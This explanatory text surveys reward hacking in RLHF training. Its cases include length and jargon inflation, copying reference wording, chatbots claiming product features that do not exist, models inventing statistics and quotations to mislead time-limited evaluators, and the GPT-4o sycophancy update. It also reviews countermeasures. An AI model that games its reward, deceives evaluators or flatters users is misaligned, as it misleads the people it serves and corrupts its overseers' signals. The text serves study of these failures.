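Length is one of the easiest exploits to measure. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit also shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. A bias of this size can lead PPO to produce long responses consistently, because each longer response that scores well makes similar responses more likely.

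In *Better Call Reward*, the model's answers looked more professional as they got worse. By the end of training, they were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. An index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. A reader without legal training might well have preferred the new answers to the original ones. But on 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and it corrected only 4 of the original model's mistakes.

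A model can also raise its score by copying the vocabulary of good answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an experiment by Wahi in which an automatic search rewrote a model's prompt without changing its weights. One rewrite raised the match between the model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23% to 80% by imitating their wording, but the model was no more precise at finding defects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds flattery and invented reasoning to these exploits and treats them as complementary, so a policy that can no longer use one may still have others.

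### How well the countermeasures work

Early stopping works only if somebody measures true quality during training. *Evaluation Blindness* points out that the decline does not show in the reward and KL curves, and that many teams omit a separate evaluation or run one only at the end. The legal model lost a third of its accuracy between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, so an evaluation at the end came too late. Each check also needs enough data. A win rate based on 200 human comparisons has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not the start of a gradual decline.

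Capping the reward removes the incentive for extreme scores. If scores span at most $B$ points, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. For a range of 2 points, this factor is 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ but more than $10^{17}$ at $\beta = 0.05$, so a cap gives little protection with the weak penalties common in practice. The cap also has to be low enough to affect the flaw. In the earlier example, a cap at 1 would keep the bluff at 1% for any $\beta$, while a cap at 2 would change nothing. But with a low cap, the policy can no longer learn which of two responses above it is better.

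Kwa and colleagues recommend limiting or reshaping rewards only where the extreme values aren't real. Atari researchers clip score changes to between −1 and 1 without apparent harm, but a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. The limit must also apply to each response, because a policy could reach a limit on the average reward through a few extreme exploits while leaving its other answers unchanged. These arguments are theoretical, and Kwa and colleagues do not test them by training policies with reshaped rewards.

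Restricting one part of the reward, such as its length component, has had disappointing results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective. The correction changed the win rates possible at each KL divergence, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied most heavily on length. Correcting for length leaves the reward model's other errors in place, and the policy can exploit those instead. The test didn't involve PPO, so a length constraint could behave differently there.

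The evidence for better reward models is stronger, although the gains are modest. *APLOT* (2025) trains a reward model with a margin that adapts to each comparison. In a best-of-N test, the score from a 27-billion-parameter gold model kept rising over the whole range of KL divergence tested. After PPO training, the policy averaged 58.6 points on a set of evaluations, compared with 55.7 with a standard reward model and 56.9 with the closest alternative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for combining several reward models, since teams can't always use a much larger one.

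A reward model's accuracy matters most on the best responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by an extra factor of 22,000, so the final policy consists mostly of responses near the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly and all the rest incorrectly can support nearly the best possible win rate at a moderate KL divergence. A reward model can therefore have good average accuracy but fail on the responses that PPO will eventually produce.

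Refreshing the reward model addresses this by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses. If a team uses $k$ reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance $d$, Gao and colleagues estimate that the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

compared with using a single reward model throughout. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time. Going from one reward model to two adds $0.69\,bd$, a third adds $0.41\,bd$ and a fourth $0.29\,bd$, so each refresh helps less than the last.

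Simulations with a gold model fit this pattern. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation decreased with each iteration, but the improvement began to level off after three iterations, and the problem never disappeared. The most robust approach was to restart the policy from the original model each time, so that it didn't keep behaviour learned from earlier, less accurate reward models. Restarting also discards some useful learning, and the paper reports that it leaves less room for optimisation.

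## What happens when the human verdict comes late or is mistaken?

Late verdicts do little harm as long as the software matches them to the right behaviour. Mistaken verdicts are more dangerous, because PPO reinforces behaviour that people wrongly approve. In experiments with human evaluators, PPO made wrong answers more convincing but hardly raised the share of right answers. New labels don't solve this if they come from people the policy has already learned to convince.

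### Trainers who react after a lag

Someone watching a simulated car can press one key to approve and another to disapprove, but by the time the finger moves, the car has already done something else. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this lag in a framework called TAMER, which predates PPO. They assumed that each keypress refers to a single recent action and described the trainer's delay by a probability density $f$. If an action began $t_i$ seconds before the keypress and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

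$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The shares add up to 1. Nothing that happened in the last 0.2 seconds gets any credit, because people can't react that fast.

In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent took a new action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone treated every feedback delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a keypress comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

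TAMER uses these shares to learn a model of the trainer's approval, then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It ignores future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered where an action leads. It also does not update its model when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared 66 lines on average. The best methods without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. Tetris was slow enough for people to judge each move separately, so only Mountain Car tested the delay rule. In Mountain Car, TAMER beat a well-tuned conventional learner for about five episodes and then roughly matched it, but that comparison doesn't isolate the delay rule's contribution.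 *Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version with neural networks, tested a delay range of up to four seconds, and its agents outperformed their trainers after seven minutes of training.

RLHF mostly avoids the problem of late verdicts because labellers judge finished responses. The software records which response each verdict belongs to, so it doesn't matter whether the labeller takes five seconds or five minutes, although PPO still has to divide the credit among the response's tokens. In a live product, however, a thumbs-down on the third reply may be about the first. Knox and Stone left open what to do when an action's results appear much later, and spreading credit over the last few seconds doesn't help in that case.

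### Labels that lag behind the policy

In RLHF, the more common delay is between the responses people judged and the ones the policy writes now. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether newer labels help. In their offline version, people judged only the original model's text, before PPO started. In the online version, they went on judging the policy's text during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. If $N_0$ labels are ready at the start and $N$ is the final total, the number required after a fraction $x$ of training is

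$$N_0 + (N - N_0)\big(1-(1-x)^2\big)$$

Three quarters of the additional labels had to arrive in the first half of training, when the policy was presumably changing fastest. PPO paused whenever the labellers fell behind.

Online labels made no real difference for cheerful or descriptive writing, where people chose the online model's text 50% and 52% of the time. For summaries, they preferred the online model 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit without explaining the difference. The size of this advantage is uncertain because differences between training runs can evidently be just as large. In the same comparisons, people preferred a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels only 40% of the time over one trained on 30,000.

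Collecting labels online kept the reward model more current but made its errors harder to find. It also meant that a bug in labelling, reward modelling or PPO stopped the whole process. Bad labellers were hard to catch before their labels had been used to train the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues partly blame this for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

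They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model during each PPO run. Anthropic's Bai and colleagues (2022) used a similar schedule in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons.

Later work suggests that fresh samples can help as much as a much larger number of old ones. In *LIONs* (2024), a model already trained on 10,000 comparisons went through one round of DPO on up to 10,000 newly sampled ones, and then performed about as well as a model trained on 100,000 old comparisons. The gain was modest, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 old comparisons had raised the Arena-Hard score only from 12.7 to 14.9. The new labels also apparently came from a reward model, which makes them much cheaper than human verdicts but no more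 reliable than that model.

Sampling new responses can also help without new labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the comparisons cover the possible responses globally, while partial coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning, where only the responses are new.

### Verdicts before the consequences

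Even a verdict given promptly on the latest policy can come too early. *RLHS* used three advice tasks, on shopping, restaurants and online courses, in which the chatbot had the details of three options and the user didn't. A user who chose nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose choice failed a stated requirement got −1. Otherwise, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

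A large language model played the users and judges. With immediate feedback, it compared conversations as soon as they ended. With hindsight feedback, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the user bought really had 8K resolution. These are the shopping results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
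|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that didn't meet their needs. They were still almost perfectly satisfied, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Satisfaction rose steadily during training as utility fell, so anyone watching only the ratings would have thought the training was working.

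The gap between rating and utility was larger with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO optimised the same flawed feedback harder.

Hindsight helps because the chatbot can no longer raise its score by making the user too optimistic. The simulator generates the outcome without access to the conversation, so a false claim about a television can influence what the user buys but not what the television actually does. The simulator can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still useful. With the small chatbot model itself as the simulator, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12.

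How far ahead the simulation looks also matters. If the reward at each step can vary by at most $B$ and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, stopping after $N$ steps leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}B}{1-\gamma}$$

in the comparison between two outcomes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, that is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Advice on a career would need a much longer simulation than advice on a television, and probably a less reliable one.

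The team also ran a study with 200 people, using models trained with DPO. On a five-point scale, participants rated the immediate-feedback model 3.74 and the hindsight model 3.69. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the immediate-feedback model's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight model's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% for the immediate-feedback model and 23% for the hindsight model. The pattern held with real evaluators, though they were shopping to meet assigned requirements and none of them used a PPO model.

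### When people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested PPO with human evaluators. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

For the reading task, the team tried a general reward model, trained on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and a specific one, trained on human judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward was modelled on what evaluators did in a pilot study. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators' own verdicts.

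| Result | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after PPO | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the specific reward, evaluators choosing between two possible answers did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after PPO as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task each time and spending slightly longer on the programs after PPO.

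The trained models had become better at what evaluators check. They invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves partway through. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but it was easier to reject because its structure made the mistake visible.

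A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, more answers were right, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and the models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. But the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, so giving labellers more time doesn't guarantee a safe reward.

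These results also show that fresh labels have limits. If a team asked the same evaluators to judge the new policy, they would approve wrong answers more often than they did in the first batch. Retraining the reward model on these new labels could reinforce the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem arose in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

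The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful feedback signal can lead training to favor flattery over honesty if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Only the weighting has changed, and training could be smooth in both cases.

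OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it shared a weakness with the new training reward. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first notice, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

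OpenAI's account doesn't establish that PPO was the cause. The company says it used reinforcement learning but doesn't name the algorithm, and any method that makes highly rated replies more likely could have produced the same behaviour. It also doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

### A reward error found two models later

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" largely to an optional "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was roughly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

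OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is better evidence than the GPT-4o account, because it identifies a particular reward and measures how often it favoured those words. But OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward was learned from human judgements, and again doesn't mention PPO.

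The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the model's own outputs were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Users and employees noticed the words, but no evaluation collapsed and no training metric spiked. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause.
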